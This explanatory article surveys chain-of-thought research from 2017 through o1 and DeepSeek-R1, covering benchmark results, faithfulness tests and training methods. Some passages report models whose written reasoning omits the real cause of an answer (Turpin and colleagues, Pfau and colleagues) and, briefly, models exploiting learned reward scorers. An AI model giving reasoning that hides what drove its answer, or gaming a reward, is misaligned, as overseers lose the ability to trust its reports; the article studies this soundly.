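# Chain of thought as reasoning: how views changed from 2022 prompting to o1

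## What did the 2022 prompting papers show, and did they call it reasoning?

Chain of thought usually means the intermediate steps that a language model writes in ordinary language before its final answer. In 2022, researchers at Google and the University of Tokyo found that large models solve many more arithmetic and logic problems when the user prompts them to write these steps. People have argued ever since about whether the steps are reasoning. The argument changed after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write long chains of thought, and "reasoning model" became a product category.

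A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, the software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of a hundred tokens therefore takes about a hundred runs, and each run goes through the same fixed stack of layers, however hard the question is.

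The prompt is the text that the user supplies at the start. It changes which continuations are probable without changing the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A user can steer the model by putting a few solved problems before the new one (a few-shot prompt) or by giving an instruction with no solved problems (a zero-shot prompt).

### Training on written steps

The idea that a model should show its working is older than 2022. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written solutions, which they called rationales. Their model produced a small program that wrote out a rationale, did arithmetic along the way, and then picked one of five options. It picked correctly 36.4% of the time, while the baselines scored about 20%, which is what guessing would give. Most of the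 problems it solved needed only one or two operations. Ling and colleagues called the rationale "a more faithful representation of the steps used in computing the answer" than an explanation written afterwards, because the rationale came first and led to the answer.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. GSM8K became the main test in the papers that followed. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on full written solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to give the final answer alone. In explaining how they labelled solutions as right or wrong, they also noted that some reach the correct answer by "flawed reasoning".

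Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) gave a simple explanation in *Show Your Work* of why writing out steps helps a language model. A model that must answer at once has to do all its computation in one pass through its layers. If it writes steps first, it gets another pass for each token it writes, and it can read earlier results from its own text instead of carrying everything in its internal activations. Nye and colleagues called the space for these steps a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the model learned to write that 9 and 7 leave 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, and then the answer, 86.

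When Nye and colleagues trained a model to evaluate polynomials, it scored 50.7% with a scratchpad and 31.8% without one. They also tried the method without training. Putting four worked examples in the prompt of a much larger model raised its score on the same task from 8.8% to 20.1%. So the idea of using worked steps in the prompt alone, which became famous in 2022, had already been tried on a small scale and on narrow algorithmic tasks. The steps did not always help. When Nye and colleagues trained a model on only 374 tasks to predict the output of real Python programs, it scored 5% with a scratchpad and 10% without one.

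### Eight worked examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did without the training used in earlier work and tested a wider range of tasks. They wrote out solutions to eight word problems in short, plain sentences, put these at the start of the prompt, and gave the model a new question. The comparison prompt showed example questions with only their final answers.

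The best-known example in the 2022 papers is a word problem about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt began with a solved problem about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3. When that solution gave only the answer, the model replied 27 to the cafeteria problem. When it also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The scratchpad explanation fits this case well, because once the 3 is in the text, the model only has to add 6 to it.

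The main result was that chain-of-thought prompting raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. This was just above the previous best of 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on the task and paired with a second model to check its solutions. According to the paper's change log, the first version, from January 2022, had results only for LaMDA, an older Google model that gained much less, and the second version added PaLM.

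| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Wei and colleagues concluded from numbers like these that the method brings gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters. They found that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often scored lower as a result. Larger models did generally gain more, but the threshold doesn't fit well with the paper's own data. PaLM at 62 billion parameters tripled its score on GSM8K, and on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems, it went from 7.3% to 73.7%. LaMDA, at more than twice that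 size, gained far less on both tests, so something about the model besides its size evidently mattered too.

The gains also depended on the problem. On questions that take a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without writing out steps, and GPT-3 scored about two points lower with them. Results on commonsense questions were mixed. PaLM rose from 68.6% to 77.8% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, while GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on the multiple-choice set CommonsenseQA.

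The arithmetic gains persisted when other people wrote the examples. Two other co-authors wrote their own solutions to the same eight problems, and LaMDA did slightly better with theirs than with the originals (15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K). With examples by crowd workers who had no background in machine learning, it scored about 12.6%, still nearly double the baseline. On other tasks, the wording mattered a great deal. Accuracy at tracking coin flips ranged from 99.6% with one person's examples to 71.4% with another's. For reversing a five-item list, two co-authors could not write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that gave perfect accuracy.

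### Three control experiments

On GSM8K, the largest LaMDA model scored 6.5% when prompted with examples that gave only answers and 14.3% when the examples included full steps. To find out what about the steps raised scores, Wei and colleagues tested three deflationary explanations by changing one feature of the prompt at a time.

To test whether the equation was the only useful part of the written steps, the researchers prompted the model to write just an equation before the answer. It scored 5.4%. In one question it got wrong, Mike scores 4 points in his first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. The equation takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points. It happens to equal 9, the correct total, but the model also got the arithmetic wrong. With full sentences, it first found the 5 points from the second period and then added. On easier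 problems, the equation alone gave most of the improvement. On ASDiv, another set of word problems, the model scored 40.1% with bare answers, 45.9% with equations and 46.6% with full steps.

Another possibility is that any extra tokens may help, because each one gives the model another pass. To test this, the model had to write a row of dots, as long as the equation would have been, before answering. It scored 6.4%, no better than the baseline. This is good evidence that the words mattered in these models, but weaker evidence that extra computation doesn't help in general, since nobody had trained the models to do anything useful while writing dots.

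Scores depended on whether the model wrote its steps before or after its answer, which is evidence against the remaining possibility, that worked examples merely remind the model of relevant knowledge. If that were all they did, the order should not matter. With the steps after the answer, the score was 6.1%. On joining the last letters of two names, the model scored 77.5% with the steps first and zero with the answer first.

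### Reading the steps by hand

Wei and colleagues also read a sample of 50 chains of thought from LaMDA that ended in a correct answer, and found the logic and arithmetic sound in nearly all of them. There were two exceptions according to the main text and one according to the appendix. In the appendix's example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go inside to eat, and the problem asks how many are left. The model worked out that 12 swim and 12 eat, then gave the correct answer of 12 without doing the subtraction.

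Among 50 chains that ended in a wrong answer, 46% needed only a small repair, such as correcting a calculation, swapping a number or adding one missing step. The other 54% had major errors. Nearly all of these involved a misunderstanding of the question, and some included a statement that did not follow from the one before it.

The first sample is more reassuring but also more selective, since LaMDA solved only about one GSM8K problem in seven. Judging from both samples together, roughly half of all the chains it wrote on this test had serious faults, though this is a rough estimate because each sample had only 50 chains. Wei and colleagues also warned that a correct answer is much weaker evidence of sound steps on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, because it is easier to guess one option out of two or five than to guess a free-form number.

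*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, improved the method's results without checking any steps. The original experiments used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer. Wang and colleagues instead had the model answer each question many times, sampling tokens according to their probabilities to produce a different chain on each attempt, and took the most common final answer. With 40 attempts per question, PaLM reached 74.4% on GSM8K, according to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

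Another textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), gives the intuition that several different routes lead to the same correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. Suppose 12 of 40 attempts reach the correct answer, 9, and the other 28 are spread over ten different numbers, none with more than 4 votes. Then 9 wins, although most attempts were wrong. If the mistakes cluster on one number, that number wins instead. The procedure counts only final answers and ignores the steps, so a chain with a gap in it, like the one about the penguins, gets the same vote as a perfect one.

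### "Let's think step by step"

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, May 2022) showed that the worked examples were not strictly necessary and replaced them with a single sentence. Its method prompts the model twice. The first prompt gives the question and begins the answer with "Let's think step by step", and the model continues with its steps. The second prompt repeats all of that text, including the steps, and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes with a number. The method uses a second prompt because, without examples to copy, the model has no set format for ending its answer.

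With a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, adding one general-purpose sentence to the prompt raised the MultiArith score from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, the model went from 10.4% without the sentence to 40.7% with it. Eight worked examples with steps did better than the added sentence (93.0% and 48.7%), but eight examples with only answers did far worse (33.8% and 15.6%).

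Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" did not improve results on commonsense questions. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but guessing should get about half of its yes-or-no questions right, so the 12.7% probably reflects a badly worded request for the answer. When Kojima and colleagues asked for it with the words "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the sentence and 52.3% with it. They still thought many of the chains were sensible. In one, the model reasons that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it answers "house" instead of the answer key's "child's room".

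"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" also compared sixteen opening phrases on MultiArith, where the model scored 17.7% without one. "Let's think step by step" did best. "First," reached 77.3% and "Let's think like a detective step by step" 70.3%, but "Let's think" reached only 57.5%. Phrases unrelated to the task left the model near or below its starting point, with "Abrakadabra!" at 15.5% and "It's a beautiful day" at 13.1%. "Don't think. Just feel" also made little difference, at 18.8%. "Let's think step by step" and "Let's think" mean nearly the same thing but scored more than twenty points apart, which is hard to explain if the instruction simply switches an ability on.

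A smaller experiment by Kojima and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They put worked examples from CommonsenseQA before algebra problems, which are also multiple-choice, and the score rose from 22.4% to 31.9%, more than half the gain from proper algebra examples. When they put the same examples before MultiArith problems, whose answers are numbers, the score rose only from 17.7% to 27.0%, a small part of the possible gain. They took this as support for earlier work suggesting that models learn mostly the answer format from such examples, and less about the task.

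### The word "reasoning"

Both titles attribute reasoning to the models. To "elicit" reasoning is to draw out something already there, and "zero-shot reasoner" describes a model as something that reasons. Wei and colleagues were more careful in the text of the first paper. They wrote that a chain of thought "mimics" a step-by-step thought process, but that emulating human thought "does not answer whether the neural network is actually 'reasoning'", which they left as an open question.

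"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" is also divided about what the steps reveal. It says a chain of thought offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" and suggests how it "might have arrived" at its answer, but acknowledges in parentheses that nobody can yet fully characterise the computations behind an answer. When comparing its work with research on models that explain themselves, the paper says that the purpose was to break problems into steps and that "interpretability is just a side effect". A reader could find support for either view, though the phrase about the window is easier to remember.

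Kojima and colleagues went further, borrowing terms from psychology, where "system 1" means fast, intuitive judgement and "system 2" means slow, deliberate, multi-step thought. Most of the paper uses "system-2" to describe tasks, which is reasonable because long arithmetic takes several steps whoever does it. But the discussion uses the term for something the prompt draws out of the model, listing it among "broad cognitive abilities" such as logical reasoning "or *system-2* itself". Their argument was that the gains appeared in several large models and on many kinds of task, which makes plain memorisation unlikely. However, the experiments measured only accuracy, which doesn't show that the models deliberate as people do.

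### Useful, valid, faithful

These papers tended to conflate whether a model's written steps are useful, valid, and faithful. Steps are useful if writing them makes the final answer correct more often, valid if they follow logically from the problem and from one another, and faithful if they accurately describe what led the model to its answer. Separating these questions makes much of the later dispute easier to understand.

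The 2022 evidence that chain of thought was useful was strong, at least for large models and problems with several steps. The hand check of whether the written steps were valid was encouraging for arithmetic problems with correct answers, but much less so for the rest. The penguin example shows that a model can reach a correct answer through a derivation with a gap. A model can also reason correctly and then give the wrong answer. When asked what waits alongside you in a reception area, LaMDA wrote that people were the only option that does, then chose the letter for "hotels".

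Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to test, because reading the steps is not enough to judge it. A model might recognise a familiar type of problem, reach the answer at once, and still write out a flawless derivation. Ling and colleagues had thought their rationales more faithful because they came before the answer, and Wei and colleagues likewise stressed that a chain of thought comes before the answer, while explanations usually come after. This order means the steps could shape the answer, and the control experiment with the steps moved to the end suggests that on hard problems they often did. But this does not show that the model used the steps as written, or that nothing left out of them affected the answer. Neither of the 2022 prompting papers altered a step in the middle of a chain to see whether the answer would change.

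## When did the doubts begin, and what did the first tests find?

Doubts about chain-of-thought prompting appeared within months of the first paper, which Wei and colleagues posted in January 2022. In May, Ye and Durrett published *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. They had GPT-3 and similar models explain their answers to questions about short texts, and found that an explanation could misstate the text or fail to support the answer. In June, Valmeekam and colleagues released a set of planning tests, later named *PlanBench* (2022), with puzzles such as rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. They argued that the usual tests were too simple to justify broad claims about reasoning.

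### Damaging the worked examples

In *Text and Patterns* (September 2022), Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh investigated why the method works by altering the worked examples and measuring the effect on the score. They divided each solution into symbols (such as numbers), patterns (such as equations) and the surrounding text, and changed one of these at a time. They mainly used the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM.

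| Worked examples in the prompt | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1% |
| Normal solutions | 27.4% |
| Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.7% |
| False equations | 24.4% |
| Scrambled word order, in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars* | 23.2% |
| Words without equations | 21.5% |
| People and objects that don't match the example question | 16.6% |
| Equations without words | 10.0% |

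Correct arithmetic in the examples mattered surprisingly little. The score hardly fell when the example solutions ended in equations such as "α + λ = π", which gave the model no sums to copy. Removing the words from the examples eliminated the whole gain. In one question, a crocodile grows 8 inches in 4 years, and the model has to work out how much it will grow in 13. After normal examples, the model calculated 2 inches a year and then 26 inches. After examples with equations alone, it wrote 8 × 13 = 104.

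False content reduced accuracy more on a sports task, in which the model judged whether sentences such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" were plausible. The example solutions link the player and the action to the same sport. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh made those links false, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing. They concluded that worked steps may teach a model less about how to solve a problem than about what kind of thing to write. They also called patterns crucial, but on GSM8K the prompt without equations kept about two-thirds of the gain.

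In December 2022, Wang, Min and colleagues went further in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* by making the logic of every example invalid. In one of the original examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 + 42 = 74, then subtracts 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 10 + 35 = 45, and finishes with 45 − 6 = 39. The researchers inserted the 6, which has no basis in the problem, to reach the right answer.

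On 800 GSM8K problems, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 scored 15.4% with no steps in its examples, 48.5% with valid steps and 39.5% with invalid ones. Invalid steps therefore produced about 73% of the gain that valid steps did. (Wang and colleagues report over 80–90%, but that is a share of the whole score, including what the model could do without steps.) Irrelevant steps, such as a solution to the chocolate problem that used different numbers and discussed the length of someone's hair, lowered the score to 11.0%, below the score with no steps. In 15 of 20 outputs that the researchers read, the model had also strayed from the question.

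The experiment tested what a model takes from its prompt, so it doesn't show that the model's own reasoning was invalid. When Wang and colleagues read the model's solutions, they found that it had reached almost all its correct answers by valid steps, unlike those in its examples. The model seems to have learned to solve such problems during training, and to have used the examples mostly as a guide to format and topic. This explanation fits the word "elicits" in the title of Wei and colleagues' paper, as well as Kojima and colleagues' discovery that one sentence could replace the examples. It counts against the idea that people were teaching the model to reason by showing it how.

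### Shanahan's objection

The same month, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London raised an objection that no test score could settle. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, he argued that a language model computes which words are likely to come next, given the distribution of words in its training text. When asked who first walked on the Moon, it supplies a likely continuation, which he thought was quite different from knowing the fact as a person does. He accepted saying that a model stores or encodes knowledge, since people say the same of an encyclopedia. But "know", "believe" and "think" normally imply more, including some ability to check a belief against the world, and he warned that using these words loosely would mislead people about the systems.

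Shanahan applied the same caution to chains of thought. He argued that a model that appears to reason is imitating well-formed arguments in its training text or prompt, without the guarantees of a program that follows rules of logic. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "reasoning", but it doesn't show how much a model can do by imitation. A model that imitates sound arguments closely enough will often produce sound arguments itself. The model that Wang and colleagues tested mostly did so when it got the answer right.

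### Does the chain report what led to the answer?

A chain of thought can be valid and still leave out the real cause of the answer. In May 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested for this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a cue to the prompt that would push the model towards a particular answer, then checked whether the chain mentioned it. In one version, the answer to every worked example was option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the new question, but their chains gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. The AI company Anthropic later used the same method on reasoning models.

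Turpin and colleagues designed their prompts to mislead the model, so their result shows that a chain can omit a decisive influence but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Two months later, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), a team almost entirely from Anthropic, examined ordinary questions with no misleading cues added. The researchers had a 175-billion-parameter chat model write 100 chains, averaging four sentences, for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. They then altered the chains and checked whether the model's answers changed.

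In one experiment, researchers cut the chain short after each sentence and made the model answer at once. If it already gave the same answer as with the full chain, the remaining sentences had made no difference. In another, they had a second model insert a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The original chain multiplied the two and reached the correct 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so in this case it was clearly using the written reasoning.

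| Test | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Effect of cutting short | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
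| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The last two columns summarise how often tampering changed the answer, averaged over different points in the chain, with 0 meaning never. Writing out the full chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems that Ling and colleagues collected in 2017, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tests. A model can also rely on its chain while gaining little accuracy from it. On LogiQA, the steps raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on them more than they did on any other test except AQuA.

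Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the exact wording of the chains carried hidden information. They had another model paraphrase the chains without seeing the question, and accuracy stayed almost the same. Replacing the chain with rows of dots gave no improvement over answering directly, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' result.

The implications for faithfulness are harder to judge. If tampering with the chain changes the answer, the model is using the chain, but something the chain omits may also influence the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring the chain, or it may be able to reach the same answer with or without it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent way to observe the model's internal process and compare the chains with it.

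They nevertheless took one result as a sign that larger models wrote less faithful chains on most of these tasks. Using a simpler measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain, they found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one on seven of the eight tests.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, disputed this measure. They found a similar trend in Meta's Llama 2 models, but noticed that a weak model can give the same answer twice because it favours one letter. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, measured how often a model without a chain still picked the same letter, and divided the original score by that figure. The corrected scores closely followed accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit). They argued that a model's chains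 don't become unfaithful just because it gets better at the task.

Some of that correlation probably comes from the correction itself, which pushes accurate models' scores up. A weak model that always picks A gives the same letter before and after shuffling, so its corrected score is 1. An accurate model might give the same answer with and without a chain 95% of the time. With four options, shuffling leaves the correct answer under the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so this model's score is 0.95 ÷ 0.25 = 3.8. Even so, the basic complaint is sound. A person's written working for a sum can be honest even if they could have done the sum in their head.

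### What written tokens can compute

A model can often do without its chain of thought, but a mathematical result from February 2024 shows that the steps can help it reach an answer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. With enough gates, a circuit can carry out any computation on inputs of a given length.

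Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, if it writes on the order of T intermediate tokens. T may grow with the length of the input, but no faster than a polynomial. In the proof, the transformer writes one token for each gate, recording that gate's output. For example, suppose a circuit computes NOT x and then combines the result with y in an AND gate. If x is 0 and y is 1, the transformer writes 1 for the NOT gate. It then looks up that 1 and the value of y, and writes 1 for the AND gate. The circuit's wiring is stored in the position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the text. At each step, they supply the type of the next gate and the locations of its inputs.

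The written tokens are part of the computation here because later steps read them, as in Nye and colleagues' account of the scratchpad. Without them, a transformer with limited numerical precision can't determine whether a long enough string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Li and colleagues thought dots had not helped in Wei and colleagues' experiment because a dot doesn't carry a result forward to later steps.

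None of this shows that GPT-3 or PaLM used their steps this way. The theorem proves that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them, and it allows a different network for each input length. The proof also uses only 0s and 1s as tokens, not sentences about chocolates. Li and colleagues did train small transformers on problems such as tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the level of guessing, while models trained on correct intermediate results did well. So training can produce such behaviour, at least when someone supplies the right steps.

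Two months later, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that meaningless tokens can sometimes help too. They trained a small model (34 million parameters) to decide whether a list of digit groups contains three that add up to zero, adding each digit position separately and counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. On lists of twelve three-digit groups, the model scored 66%, close to guessing, when it answered at once, and 100% when it first produced a row of dots.

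Dots can help on this problem because it splits into independent parts. At each dot, the network can add one pair of items internally, and a later layer can check every sum for a matching third item. The dots allow many calculations in parallel, but they can't pass a result back to the first layer as a written step can. The skill was also hard to learn. Models trained only on dots gained nothing, and models trained on chains in which each step depended on earlier results failed to learn it in eight of nine runs. Models needed training on chains that divided the problem into independent sums.

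Pfau and colleagues therefore thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler tokens, but warned that a chain of thought could in principle describe one process while the model carried out another. Since then, a model has benefited from filler without special training. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Greenblatt found that 300 tokens of counting raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts.

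### Where matters stood in 2024

By the spring of 2024 it was clear that written steps could help, and the dispute had moved on to how much. In May, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati returned to the blocks puzzles in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024). In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the model must build one stack in a given order. GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such puzzles with no examples, 5.0% with "Let's think step by step", and 59.3% with worked examples for exactly this kind of puzzle. But the examples showed stacks of only two or three blocks, and accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller, although the procedure stayed the same. A conventional planning program solved every puzzle.

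Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of learning a general procedure. The failure on taller stacks is better evidence for this than their claim that only the narrowest prompt kept anything like the full gain, which their own numbers don't clearly support. A more general prompt, which explained how to solve any blocks puzzle, brought GPT-4 to 51.3%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 37.1% with the general prompt and 24.5% with the narrow one.

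Stechly and colleagues found similar failures in arithmetic. Every model they tested could solve all 118 sums with one-digit numbers and a one-digit result, yet GPT-4 Turbo failed on long expressions made of such sums. They argued that accumulating errors could not be the cause, since the models made no mistakes on the individual sums. This doesn't quite follow, because a model can also copy part of a long expression wrongly or lose its place. Tracking coin flips was an exception. With Wei and colleagues' prompt, accuracy stayed above 90% up to 30 steps, far more than the four tested in the original paper.

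*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, September 2024) gave the broadest picture of where chain-of-thought prompting helped. It combined 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published results, writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

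Sprague and colleagues then separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models turn word problems into short Python programs, and compared what happened when the model gave the result at once, worked through the program in writing, or handed it to a computer to run. In many cases, having a plan accounted for little of the improvement. Working through the program in writing helped much more, and running it on a computer usually did best. They called chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to tools that run programs.

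This is a modest result for a method that people had credited with unlocking reasoning, but it applies only to prompting. Sprague and colleagues urged researchers to move on to other approaches, including models trained much more on writing chains of thought. OpenAI released o1 the same month.

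## What changed when models were trained to reason, and what did "reasoning" come to mean?

The idea of training a model on its own chains of thought appeared in March 2022, two months after Wei and colleagues' first paper. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid paying people to write out solutions. Problems with only a final answer are much easier to find, so the researchers had the model write the solutions and kept the ones that reached the correct answer.

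### Keeping the solutions that work

STaR prompts a model with about ten worked examples, and the model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each problem in a training set. A program discards every chain that ends in a wrong answer. The researchers train the original model on the remaining chains, use the improved model to write a new batch, and repeat the process until accuracy stops rising.

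A model learns nothing this way from problems it never solves, so Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answer to each problem it had failed, as a hint, and asked it for a solution that reached that answer. They removed the hint before training, as if the model had found the answer unaided. Some of the training chains were therefore unfaithful by design, because they omitted the hint that had determined the answer.

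With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, STaR reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 36.6% for chain-of-thought prompting alone and 60.0% for training on answers without reasoning. On GSM8K, the three methods scored 10.7%, 3.1% and 5.8%, in that order. A random guess among CommonsenseQA's five options passes the filter a fifth of the time. Some chains that passed only asserted that the chosen answer had the property in the question. When the researchers sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, chains with bad reasoning passed more often, and in arithmetic the chains eventually became meaningless.

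Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that STaR approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In STaR a wrong solution has no effect. Later methods also make wrong solutions less likely, a step that Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind included when Zhou (2025), in *LLM Reasoning*, a Stanford lecture, went through the history. One such method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

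advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model again learns nothing from the problem.

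A reward can also depend on individual steps in a solution. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a second model to judge each step. Such a model can in principle catch a lucky guess that a check of the final answer would miss.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which credits "large-scale reinforcement learning" but gives no recipe. Its main evidence is a pair of graphs in which o1's accuracy on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rises steadily with the computation spent on training and on answering. Both graphs use a logarithmic scale for computation, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. Wei and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that a chain of thought lets a model spend more computation on problems with more steps. With o1, a company could deliberately scale up that computation.

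On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each and 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts. It reached 93% when a separately trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts, so that score measures the model and the scoring function together. For the older GPT-4o, OpenAI reported 12% in the main text but 9.3% in the appendix. The table below uses the appendix figures, where taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score to only 13.4%. Human judges preferred an early version of o1, o1-preview, to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. Sprague and colleagues had found a similar pattern for prompting.

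In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes how it trained two reasoning models. For the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a base model (one trained only to predict text) and applied GRPO directly, with no human-written solutions. It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided learned scoring models for these tasks, including those that judge single steps, because it had seen models exploit them.

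| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, by vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% (64 attempts) |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% (64 attempts) |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% (64 attempts) |
| R1-Zero, at the start of training | 15.6% | |
| R1-Zero, after training | 77.9% | 86.7% (16 attempts) |
| R1 | 79.8% | |

The DeepSeek figures come from a revised version of the paper. As R1-Zero's accuracy rose, its traces grew longer, though the reward did not depend on length. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the traces of the second model, R1, easier to read, DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples written in a more conversational style, then added a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, and an intermediate version trained on the conversational examples scored only 59.0% on AIME before further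 training recovered the lost accuracy.

DeepSeek also reported that worked examples in the prompt, the technique that had started the field in 2022, consistently made R1 perform worse. It advised users to state the problem without examples.

### The "stream of thought"

Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, later worked at OpenAI. In *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, lecture slides from after o1's release, Wei wrote that chain-of-thought prompting is limited because it draws on the kind of reasoning people publish on the internet, rather than "the inner 'stream of thought'" that was wanted. Wei's invented sample of such a stream includes "Actually this seems wrong" and "let me try something else", the kind of lines people usually delete before showing anyone a solution.

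An example from *DeepSeek-R1* shows the difference. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The textbook method is to square twice, factor the result into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, and keep the one root that satisfies the original equation. The model R1-Zero squared twice and reached the same polynomial in unfactored form. Later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek presented this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink, and reported a sudden rise in its use of the word "wait" during training.

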